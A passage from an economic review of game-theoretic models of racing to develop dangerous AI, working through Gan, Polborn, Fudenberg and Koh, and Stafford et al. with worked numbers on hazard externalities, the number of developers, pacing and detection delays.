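Gan also asks how much of the difference between 75% and 6% is due to the contest and how much to the hazard externality. Answering this requires a fourth case, in which developers still compete for the prize, but each counts the full harm its own hazard does to the industry. A developer then loses V instead of V/N by finishing a month earlier, while its gains stay the same. The hurdle falls to r + κ(N−1)π/N, or 2.75% a month. Developers would use 3.1% of their computing power for research, and Gan's formula for finishing dates gives a takeoff of about 37 months.

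| | Prize depends on finishing date | Prize by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer counts one third of the harm | Hurdle 8.25%, risk 75% | Hurdle 0.75%, risk 12% |
| Each developer counts all of the harm | Hurdle 2.75%, risk 33% | Hurdle 0.25%, risk 6% |

Removing both the contest and the externality lowers the risk from 75% to 6%. If we remove the contest first, the risk falls to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If we remove the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, which is 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

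The order matters because the effects of the contest and the externality multiply. The contest raises the developer's private gain from finishing a month earlier from 0.25% to 2.75%, a factor of 11. The externality then triples the hurdle, because the developer compares this gain with only a third of the harm. Together they raise the hurdle by a factor of 33, so it makes little sense to ask which of them causes the race.

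Removing the externality alone would still cut the risk by 42 percentage points, so the 91% does not mean that the externality is unimportant. The average of 65% favours neither order, but no actual policy corresponds to it. The top right cell of the table describes a policy that only shares out the prize, and the bottom left cell describes one that only makes developers pay for the harm to their rivals.

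Gan also reports that the contest accounts for 94% of the gap between the hurdles in the race and under the common rule. That percentage comes almost directly from the imposed racing speed. Changing the size of the prize and refitting κ would leave it exactly the same, so it isn't independent evidence that the prize matters.

### A lower level of danger

Gan repeats the calculation for a takeoff with a 25% risk at full speed. The common rule now reduces the risk only to 3.8%, so the rule can achieve less, and the contest accounts for a smaller part of the difference.

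| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month in the race | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the risk reduction due to the contest if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
| The same if the externality goes first | 39% | 20% |
| Mean of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

Part of this change comes from how Gan fits the model. The developers still devote 50% of their computing power to research, but a month of delay would now reduce their hazard much less. A weak contest is enough to keep them at that speed, so the fitted κ falls to about 0.01. A one-year lead then multiplies a developer's odds by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 before, so the lower-risk case also describes a market in which being first hardly matters.

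It isn't obvious why a safer technology should have such a market. If κ stayed at 0.075, the hurdle would remain at 8.25% a month while the value of a month would be far lower, and developers would put as much as they could into research. The 44% therefore measures only how much the contest would explain if developers were observed racing at 50% and the risk were only 25%. It isn't evidence that the prize becomes less tempting as the risk falls.

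### Where the calibration breaks down

If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium, because delay is less useful in a short takeoff. At 50% research, an extra month in the 18-month takeoff lowers the danger by 10.8% through added safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6% through longer exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the reduction is almost the same, at 11.0%, but the increase is 6.4% because the same total danger is spread over half the time.

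In the nine-month case, the value of a month rises until developers use 16% of their computing power for research and falls after that. At 50%, the stopping condition therefore marks the worst nearby choice instead of the best. A developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by slowing almost to a halt or by racing as hard as possible. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and lets the research share adjust, developers choose the maximum of 95%, and the probability of catastrophe is 77%. The assumed speed therefore does not hold, but the contest still rewards haste, and developers race harder than in the baseline.

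The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. The value of a month at 50% research is then less than 0.75%, the hurdle that discounting and the externality produce on their own. At a risk of 10%, it is 0.63%. Developers would then use more than half of their computing power for research even if the prize were awarded by lottery, so none of the gap would be due to the contest. As the full-speed risk falls toward this limit, the share of the gap that disappears when the contest is removed shrinks from 58% at a risk of 20% to 35% at 15%, and reaches zero at the limit.

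The fit fails in two further cases, both of which make waiting less useful than the baseline assumes. In one, more than about 79% of the technology's danger comes from having systems in use rather than from building new ones. In the other, safety research is so unproductive that the one-year pause leaves a risk above about 49%. Gan also changes one input at a time while keeping the full-speed risk at 25% or more. In these variations, removing the contest first closes 69% to 96% of the gap.

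### Constant effort and fixed safety

The developers in this model choose one research share and never revise it. They can't speed up when a rival pulls ahead, agree to slow down together once the danger becomes clear, or move quickly through the early stages and more slowly through the later ones.

This affects the common rule at least as much as the race. Gan's formulas imply that developers under the rule take 64 of the 69 months to reach the middle of the capability index. The second half, where a full-speed takeoff accumulates three quarters of its hazard, takes them less than five months, compared with about three in the race. The rule therefore makes the takeoff safer mainly by giving developers a long time to learn before they build the most dangerous systems. By the midpoint, this extra learning has cut the hazard of developing a given system at a given pace to about one seventieth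 of its level at the same stage of the race.

The AI Futures Project criticises constant limits on research computing for this pattern. It argues that most of the extra time comes at low levels of capability, whereas time is more valuable late in the takeoff, when the risks are higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, and its results protect fully against later systems. An early delay is then better than a late one, because it brings the same knowledge with less exposure. If the AI Futures Project is right, the risk from a 69-month takeoff with a constant research share would be considerably higher than 6%, and a rule that slowed developers towards the end would work better.

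Gan also has to fix the share of computing power that goes to safety. Revenue from customers doesn't appear in the payoff, so developers free to choose would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety research. Real developers need that revenue, partly to pay for more computing power. Because the share is fixed, the model explains why competition makes developers go faster, but it can't show whether competition also makes them devote a smaller share of their computing power to safety.

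## How the number of developers changes the risk

An additional developer can raise the total risk in three ways. First, it could cause a catastrophic accident itself. Second, each developer takes into account a smaller share of the harm its own haste does, because a catastrophe would also destroy the new developer's business. Third, each developer has one more rival to beat, which may lead it to hurry, although a developer with many rivals may instead decide that its chances of winning are too poor to justify the expense.

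Which effect dominates depends partly on what the modeller holds fixed when a developer enters.

| What stays the same | The situation it describes |
|---|---|
| Each developer's hazard at a given pace | A new company enters with its own money, chips and accidents |
| Total hazard at a given pace | No physical situation, but it isolates the change in incentives |
| Total resources | One company splits into two or, in reverse, two companies merge |

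### What patent races predict

Economists studied how rivals affect research effort long before anyone modeled races that could cause a catastrophe. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury assumes that each firm pays for its research once, at the start, and that the amount determines its success rate. Each firm then invests less when it has more rivals, but the invention still tends to arrive sooner because more firms are working on it. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) assume instead that firms pay for research continuously until one succeeds, and in their model each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals.

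If a firm pays for its research once, an extra rival makes the payment less likely to earn a return but doesn't reduce it. If the firm instead pays throughout the race, its spending stops when a rival succeeds. An extra rival also makes staying in the race less valuable, so the firm gives up less when its own research ends the race.

In the two-rate race, neither result affects the eventual chance of catastrophe, because effort cancels out. Both matter when the catastrophe rate rises faster with effort than the success rate does. In the earlier example, each developer exerting effort x has a success rate of 0.1x a month and a catastrophe rate of 0.05x², so the chance that catastrophe comes first is x/(2 + x). Assume that the prize is 100, that developers get nothing if they lose or a catastrophe comes first, and that nobody discounts the future. Effort costs either 5.56x² once or 2.5x² a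 month, with both amounts chosen so that two developers would each exert one unit of effort.

| Developers | Effort each, cost paid once | Risk | Effort each, cost paid monthly | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 33% | 1.00 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.04 | 34% | 1.39 | 41% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 33% | 1.56 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 27% | 1.84 | 48% |

The shared hazard makes developers respond to new rivals more aggressively than they would in an ordinary patent race. If developers pay once, going from two to four lowers each one's effort by 13% without the hazard and leaves it unchanged with the hazard. If they pay monthly, the same change raises each one's effort by 29% without the hazard and by 56% with it. In this example, all a developer can lose in a catastrophe is its chance of winning. More rivals reduce that chance, so the developer has less reason to be careful.

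### When each newcomer brings its own computing power

Gan adds developers without taking computing power away from those already in the race. The table shows the hurdle for another month of delay and the resulting research share and risk. "Total hazard normalised" is the average rule. Under "hazard fixed per developer", each developer adds as much hazard at a given pace as one of the three developers in the baseline. The research shares and risks in that half of the table are approximate values implied by Gan's equations.

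| Developers | Total hazard normalised: hurdle per month | Research share | Risk | Hazard fixed per developer: hurdle per month | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% | 0.75% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% | 34% | 87% |

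In the normalised case, the takeoff shortens from 27.7 months with two developers to 18 with three and 14.6 with four. A fifth developer changes nothing, because four already devote the maximum 95% of their computing power to research.

The contest explains little of the rise in the hurdle from three developers to four. Finishing a month earlier raises a developer's own expected payoff by 2.5% with two developers, 2.75% with three and 2.7% with four, not counting the added danger. The hurdle still rises because, under the average rule, one developer finishing a month earlier adds only a quarter of V, the value of a month, to the total hazard when there are four developers, compared with a third when there are three.

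If the hazard is fixed per developer, this dilution disappears. A newcomer adds another victim, so each developer takes into account a smaller fraction of the total harm, but the hazard created by another developer's haste stays the same. The hurdle is three times the private gain, regardless of the number of developers. The part that comes from the contest peaks at three developers and then falls as more join.

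Total risk still rises, because the extra sources of hazard outweigh the slower pace. Gan finds this numerically for one to five developers, but no theorem guarantees it. For four developers to be safer than three, each one's cumulative hazard would have to fall by more than a quarter. In Gan's scenario, it falls by only about 5%. If a small drop in the hurdle led to a much larger drop in hazard, a fourth developer could make the race safer.

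### A model in which two is the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Each of N developers chooses a level x, where a higher x means fewer restrictions and a stronger technology. A catastrophe occurs if the highest x anyone chooses exceeds an unknown threshold. This is the maximum rule, so an additional developer that matches the others adds no danger.

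If no catastrophe occurs, developer i wins with probability x_i^α divided by the sum of x_j^α over all developers j. A larger α gives the least restricted technology a greater advantage. At α = 3, a developer with twice its rival's x is eight times as likely to win as that rival. Winning is worth v, losing but surviving is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1.

In any equilibrium in pure strategies (ones without random choices), all developers choose the same x, even if they value the prize differently. A developer below the maximum can always improve its chance of winning, without adding any risk, by catching up. The question is then how high the common level must be before nobody wants to exceed it. Polborn works through an example in which the probability of catastrophe, p, rises in proportion to x. In the safest equilibrium, the odds of catastrophe are

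p/(1 − p) = α × (N − 1)/N² × v/(1 + v/N).

The table uses Polborn's value of v = 0.1, which makes catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good.

| Developers | Risk at α = 3 | Risk at α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

More rivals make each developer more careful here because a small advantage is less likely to beat all of them. The developer's own loss in a catastrophe hardly shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because "Dead is dead", as Polborn puts it, however many others die too.

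This model resembles Gan's more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the factor (N − 1)/N² × v/(1 + v/N) determines the contest's effect, where N is the number of developers and v is the ratio of the prize to the rest of a developer's business. The factor is largest near N = 1 + √(1 + v). Gan's prize is worth three times the rest of the business, so the factor peaks at exactly three developers. For any v below 1, each developer after the second lowers the factor, which is why Polborn's result assumes that v is at most 1.

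So the two papers disagree partly about how much developers want to win. At v = 1, a developer would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and taking a gamble with equal chances of the prize and catastrophe. Polborn argues that almost anyone would reject this gamble if catastrophe meant death. But a company that cares only about profits might accept a higher chance of catastrophe. By Gan's numbers, a firm should risk its existing business for the prize as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 75%.

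The models also differ on whether a newcomer is an additional source of danger. In Gan's model with fixed hazards, developers race more slowly when there are more than three of them, but the total risk still rises because each adds its own hazard. Under Polborn's maximum rule, a newcomer adds no separate hazard, so the only effect is that developers are more cautious.

Polborn's result has a weakness as an argument for welcoming more competitors. It compares groups in which the developer that values the prize most has the same v, but a newcomer may value it more than anyone already in the race. Suppose α = 3 and two developers have v = 0.1. Adding a third with v = 0.1 lowers the risk from 6.7% to 6.1%, but adding a third with v = 0.5 raises it to 22%, because the other two have no reason to stay below the level it chooses.

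The result also applies only to the safest equilibrium. There is always an equilibrium in which every developer drops all restrictions, because one developer's restraint achieves nothing if the others show none. Polborn expects developers to settle on the safest equilibrium, which they would reach if they moved one after another, but this seems less certain when many developers choose at the same time. If α is high enough, dropping all restrictions is the only equilibrium, however little anyone values the prize.

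### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In 2026 Polborn returned to the subject with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, this time holding the industry's total resources fixed. In their model, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same resources, they spend more on speed in total, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

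They measure the risk conditional on somebody achieving AGI. This suggests that catastrophe comes from the winning firm's system, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, rather than from accidents at any firm along the way. If so, fragmentation raises the risk only by changing how firms spend their resources. If losing firms could also cause a catastrophe, additional firms would add risk even if no firm spent a larger share of its resources on speed.

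The model's critical market size is the size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. If the risk of doom is 40%, achieving AGI has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. If competition among five equal firms raises the risk to 60%, the expected value falls to 40 − 60 = −20.

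A firm that drops out at this point is still exposed to the danger. If the other four continue at the same risk, its expected payoff is −60. Staying in adds a one-in-five chance of the winner's 40, which raises its expected payoff to −52. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar comparison, but here the number of firms helps determine whether the race has reached the range where every firm expects a loss even if it wins.

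Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation. It also increases conditional doom risk when the number of firms is above the critical size, but in a smaller market it can reduce that risk because each firm has room to invest in both speed and safety. A limit on each firm's computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but in a small market it could also make AGI less safe when it arrives.

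### Would fewer developers be safer?

Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Gan's figures seem to favour such a limit, since the risk falls from 75% to 53% when three developers become two. But that comparison assumes that a laboratory closes and its computing power and business are lost, whereas in a merger the remaining laboratories would keep both.

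The additional computing power would make little difference in Gan's model, because developers choose a pace, and a laboratory with 50% more computing power could keep the same pace with a smaller research share. The additional business matters more, because it gives each laboratory more to lose. If three equal laboratories became two, each with 1.5 times the original business, the normalised hurdle would fall to 4.25% a month and the risk to roughly 47%. The risk would fall to about the same level if each laboratory's hazard at a given pace stayed fixed.

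Most of the benefit of having fewer developers comes from eliminating competition altogether. In Gan's normalised case, going from four developers to three lowers the risk by six percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by 47. A policy that reduced a crowded market to two rivals would miss the largest gain and leave the number of developers that Polborn considers worst. Merging all of one country's laboratories would still leave a two-sided race if another country had a comparable programme.

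A single developer would raise problems that these calculations don't include. Gan's payoffs leave out the public, so the model ignores any harm a monopoly would do to the public. The payoffs also leave out the danger of one organisation controlling a technology that could give it great economic and political power. A lower risk of catastrophe may outweigh these problems, but the models can't show that it does.

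Similar worries apply to rules that reduce the number of developers indirectly. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation to pace frontier AI development would create a cartel, benefiting incumbents such as Anthropic, because only established, wealthy companies could meet its requirements. In a model where every newcomer adds danger, keeping newcomers out counts as a benefit. Firms could therefore use such a model to defend rules that mainly protect their own position, though that possibility doesn't reduce the danger.

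The effect also depends on who enters or leaves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris describes a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private firms to be more careful. If only the winner's system is dangerous, such a project also helps whenever it beats a less careful rival. If every developer adds hazard, the project lowers total risk only if it slows its rivals or shortens the race enough to offset its own hazard.

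## Races in which developers observe one another and can pause

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses its effort once and keeps to it. If developers can watch their rivals and change speed, a pause may persuade a rival to pause too or may give the rival a lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can speed up and slow down at any time, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* firms can only stop for good.

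### Racing or keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Only the frontier creates hazard, and only while it is above a safety threshold. This threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1.

Let A_i be firm i's capability, measured in years of full-speed development, and A_j its rival's. Firm i earns a profit of

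exp(α·A_i − β·A_j)

a year until a catastrophe ends both firms' profits. Development itself costs nothing. Take α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5. A year of racing then raises a firm's own profit by 35% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at a rate of α − β, or 0.2 a year. If both advance exactly with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only 0.1 a year but there is no danger.

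Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. Profit growth works like a reduction in the discount rate r, and the hazard works like an increase. As a multiple of its current yearly profit, each firm's expected value is therefore

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which means that

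λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

In the example, this cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, which is a 9.5% risk of catastrophe in each year of racing. The discount rate cancels out of the comparison, but it must exceed α − β, or endless growth would have infinite value. At r = 0.25, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit. Racing is worth the same at a hazard of 0.1, but only 5.9 years at a hazard of 0.12.

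Below the cutoff, both firms prefer a race that is certain to end in catastrophe. At a hazard of 0.08, the catastrophe comes after 12.5 years on average, and the firms value the faster profit growth until then more than safe growth at half the speed. Someone who also counted the harm to the public would choose differently.

### Three regions

Firms may not pace even when both prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov perfect equilibria, in which strategies depend only on the current state of the race (the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold) and neither firm can gain by deviating in any state. They compare a strategy of always racing with a pacing strategy, in which a leader eventually waits for its rival, unless it would gain more by racing on, and firms with equal capabilities keep to the threshold.

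| Constant hazard above the threshold | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is the pacing strategy an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 a year | Yes | No |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the one derived above. Pacing fails below it because a firm that races alone is guaranteed at least the value it would get if both raced. The racing firm sets the frontier, so the hazard is the same as in a joint race, and its rival can never be more advanced than it would be in a joint race.

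The upper cutoff comes from the case where a leader is at the threshold and a rival behind it races regardless of what the leader does. If the leader slows to the speed at which safety improves, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. Slowing is worthwhile if λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. This cutoff is higher than the first because a leader that slows alone is still hurt by its rival's progress, whereas joint pacing slows both firms.

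Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this region, a leader can race at once or wait at the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival will race whatever happens, racing at once is worth 0.3448 and waiting is worth 0.3396, in units of the leader's initial profit. The leader therefore races, although waiting would reduce its value by only 1.5%.

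Faster progress in safety favours pacing because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.03. This effect depends partly on the hazard being constant. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes the hazard build up more slowly, because racing firms take longer to pull away from the threshold. Racing then remains an equilibrium for some hazard functions even when safety advances at almost the firms' top speed.

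When the hazard rises over time, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same two cutoffs to an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make joint racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising one. More patient firms have a higher effective hazard because they give more weight to later years, when the hazard is higher.

### When the frontier is already ahead of safety

If both firms are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues while they wait. Beyond a certain distance, the wait costs more than it is worth and the pacing strategy itself tells them to race forever. With the numbers above and r = 0.25, setting the value of waiting equal to the value of racing gives these limits:

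| Hazard per year | Longest lead over safety at which firms pause | Length of that pause | Probability of catastrophe during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 4 months of full-speed development | 7 months | 7% |
| 0.20 | 12 months | 24 months | 33% |
| 0.50 | 19 months | 38 months | 80% |

At a hazard of 0.12, firms that would have kept to the threshold from the start will not return to it once they are more than about four months ahead. At higher hazards, they will wait much longer and accept a large risk while waiting, because they expect so little from continuing to race.

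The limits depend on the assumption that pausing firms earn no more than before. If they could improve their products without adding dangerous capabilities, waiting would cost them less and they would return from further away.

### Why a high hazard ends this race

In the two-rate race with D = 0, where a catastrophe leaves a developer with nothing but causes it no further loss, mutual racing is an equilibrium however dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, always racing stops being an equilibrium above the upper cutoff. The results differ because of how a firm's slowdown affects its rival's situation.

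Suppose two firms are racing side by side and one pauses. The other becomes the only leader, so it alone determines the hazard. If the hazard is high enough, the leader does better by slowing down too. A threat to race forever is then not credible, and the firm that paused is safer than it would be against a rival committed to racing.

The two-rate race has constant rates and no state that records such a pause, so after one developer slows down for a month, both face the same problem as before. If strategies depend only on the state, a rival that is racing will keep racing whether or not the other developer pauses, so pausing achieves nothing.

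High hazard can also end the two-rate race if developers see one another stop and cannot restart. At q = 0.4, where research is more likely to end in catastrophe than success, a developer whose rival has stopped gets 50 by stopping too and 41.4 by racing on. Observation then solves the problem of trust, because the first to stop can count on the other to follow and so gets 50 instead of the 25.9 from mutual racing. At q = 0.6, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma even with observation, because the rival would get 58.1 by continuing and so would not follow.

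### Threats and the worst case

Firms may also punish a rival for breaking an understanding. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study subgame perfect equilibria, in which strategies may depend on the whole history of play but firms can make only threats they would carry out. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever once any firm stops pacing. This works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the lower cutoff stays the same.

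Punishment also makes riskier forms of cooperation possible, which may be unsafe for people outside the firms. If α exceeds the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, in some equilibria the firms take turns advancing beyond the safety threshold, which gives both a higher payoff than pacing does. The example with α = 0.3 does not meet this condition.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily, every subgame perfect equilibrium in which the firms start level at the threshold is a permanent race. In the example, r + λ would have to exceed 0.5, so with a hazard below 0.1 the discount rate would have to be above 40% a year. If firms are more patient, other outcomes remain possible.

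They also derive an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe by any given date, again for every such equilibrium. A firm that pauses leaves its rival in control of the frontier. Because the rival wants to protect its own profits, the pausing firm can count on a minimum payoff. Knowing this, a firm earlier in the race can count on a slightly higher minimum, and repeating the argument raises the minimum step by step towards a limit.

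A high cumulative hazard would push expected profits below that guarantee, so it cannot occur in equilibrium. If Λ(t) is the largest cumulative hazard by date t that is consistent with the guarantee, the probability of catastrophe by t is at most 1 − e^(−Λ(t)). The proof requires r to exceed α and safety to advance at more than 50% of the firms' top speed. The example with g = 0.5 just misses the second condition, so the bound does not apply to it.

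### Hidden capabilities

Firms can respond only to what they see, and AI companies usually have more capable models internally than the public can use. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability becomes visible to rivals, earns profit and creates danger only once the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly races can therefore build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it cannot erase that lead. In the middle region, where the hazard is above the lower cutoff but always below the upper one, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is short enough. For the worked example with r = 0.25, the formula gives these limits on the lag:

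| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.7 years |
| 0.11 | 1.4 years |
| 0.12 | 3.2 years |
| 0.14 | 9.8 years |

The length of these lags depends on how fast profits respond to capability. If all the rates in the example applied per month instead of per year, the limits would be in months, and a lag of two months would be too long at a hazard of 0.11. Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is above the upper one.

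For this version, Fudenberg and Koh require only a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't rule out empty threats. Joint racing then remains an equilibrium at any hazard, because a firm that slows down while its rival is committed to racing loses profit without reducing the danger.

They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator of frontier AI models, such as METR, track it from inside the company. Their calculation leaves out accidents with models that a firm hasn't yet deployed. Such accidents would make secret racing less attractive, because the danger would come before the profit, but they would also expose the rival to a hazard it doesn't know about.

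### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends once both firms have stopped for good. In the basic version, each firm immediately sees when the other stops.

The outcome depends on how a firm behaves once its rival has stopped. The firm keeps going as long as the proportional growth in its profit from advancing alone exceeds the hazard rate. This gives an upper bound on the frontier, the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop. A firm that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. Before that point, a firm that stopped would often let its rival take the lead.

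The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's proportional gain from its own progress does not shrink as its rival advances, so the last firm still racing never stops before this point.

One of their examples shows how far apart these points can be. A firm's market grows at a rate of 0.3 per period as its technology advances, and the firm's share depends on its lead over its rival. When the firms are level, taking customers from the rival adds 0.5 to the growth rate of profit. The hazard starts at 0.2 per period and grows at a rate of 0.4.

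| Stopping point | Periods of development | Probability of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best date if both could commit to stopping together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound in equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound in equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

The first row follows from their formula for a joint stop. The formula includes only the market growth of 0.3, because neither firm gains customers from the other when both advance together. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this kind of contest, where one firm has the role of stopping first, both firms continue to the upper bound. So even when the firms observe each other perfectly and have no doubts about each other, they stop only after a catastrophe has become more likely than not.

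### Slow detection and doubts about the rival

Suppose that when one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the other firm keeps creating danger and gaining on the firm that stopped. If the average delay is too long, no firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium even though the firms would have stopped under perfect observation.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of λ = 1, the same profit function as before with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and r = 0.1. Joint stopping is worth 10 times current profit, while joint racing is worth only 1.18 times. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the detection rate is below rα/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15 per period here, so that detection takes more than 15 periods on average. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time, but each firm still prefers the other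 to stop first, so both may keep racing for a time roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

The danger is greater when a firm suspects that its rival might be irrational and never stop. This suspicion can make faster detection harmful. A firm that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped loses little by racing until the rival stops, but if both firms reason this way, neither stops.

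The table shows the expected values of four choices, in units of current profit, using the same numbers and assuming that each firm believes there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. In the first two, a rational rival stops immediately, and in the other two, it races until it sees the firm stop.

| Average delay | Stop immediately too | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Never stop |
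|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 period | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 periods | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4 periods, stopping immediately is better than waiting for confirmation, so rational firms can stop together. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because stopping first is worth less than never stopping. With a delay of 1 period, waiting for confirmation is better than stopping immediately, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first is also still worth less than never stopping, so in every equilibrium the firms race until the catastrophe. With a delay of 0.25 periods, stopping first is worth more than never stopping, because a rational rival responds so quickly.

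Faster detection is harmful in this example when it shortens the average delay from more than 2.3 periods to between 2.3 and about 0.56. When the average delay is below about 0.56 periods, the firms are no longer certain to race forever. But even with instant detection, Fudenberg and Koh's bound allows a probability of up to 30% that two rational firms never stop.

At long delays, trust of only 8.3% is enough for firms to stop because joint racing is so dangerous in this example, with a catastrophe after one period on average. Firms would need more confidence in each other if racing were less dangerous or a joint stop less valuable.

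### Danger that persists, and danger from both firms

The results of *Racing to Ruin* change if the danger continues after both firms have stopped. A firm should then stop only once the growth of its profit from further progress falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. Only the growth of the danger now deters firms, because they face the existing level whether or not they stop.

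Suppose further progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the hazard rises by 0.05 each year. At a current hazard of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.33, which is above 0.3, so the firm stops. At a current hazard of 0.5, it is 0.09, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Existing systems also remain dangerous in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but the effect does not arise in the same way there because safety eventually catches up when firms pause.

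In both papers, only the frontier creates hazard, which makes restraint easier to analyse than it may be in practice. Under this assumption, a firm that pauses leaves all the danger under its rival's control. If each firm's technology were dangerous, a pause would remove part of the danger and make racing safer for the rival. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that stopping first might then encourage the rival to race for longer.

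Adding the firms' hazards together also widens the range in which both firms prefer joint pacing but neither would pace alone. In the example with α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, if each firm above the safety threshold adds its own hazard λ, the total hazard when both race is 2λ. Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing once λ exceeds 0.05 instead of 0.1. But a firm whose rival races regardless still gains by slowing down only if λ exceeds 0.15, because slowing down removes only its own hazard. The range therefore runs from 0.05 to 0.15.

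### When a laggard takes the risk

A less advanced developer can be the main source of danger if it can use a technology before understanding it. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both can see who is ahead. In each period, a state either waits or uses some version of the technology, and its knowledge may then rise by one level.

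A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. For a given version, the risk falls as the state's knowledge rises, reaching zero at level 3. Either state's use can cause the disaster, so the risk depends on both states, not only on the leader or the winner.

Disaster has a payoff of −1, winning 0 and losing −e, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, but can try its technology once, with a 15% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 75% chance of losing without a disaster. Waiting gives −e and trying gives −0.1 − 0.75e, so the laggard should try if e is above 0.4. In the full model a laggard may still catch up, which gives it another reason to wait.

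Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard gambles on using its less advanced technology only if enmity is high and that technology has a reasonable chance of winning. If the laggard then catches up, the risk falls, because it can use an equally capable version with better knowledge. If enmity is low or its technology is too weak, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous because both states then start using the technology. So whether a close race is safer depends on what the laggard would have done while it was behind.

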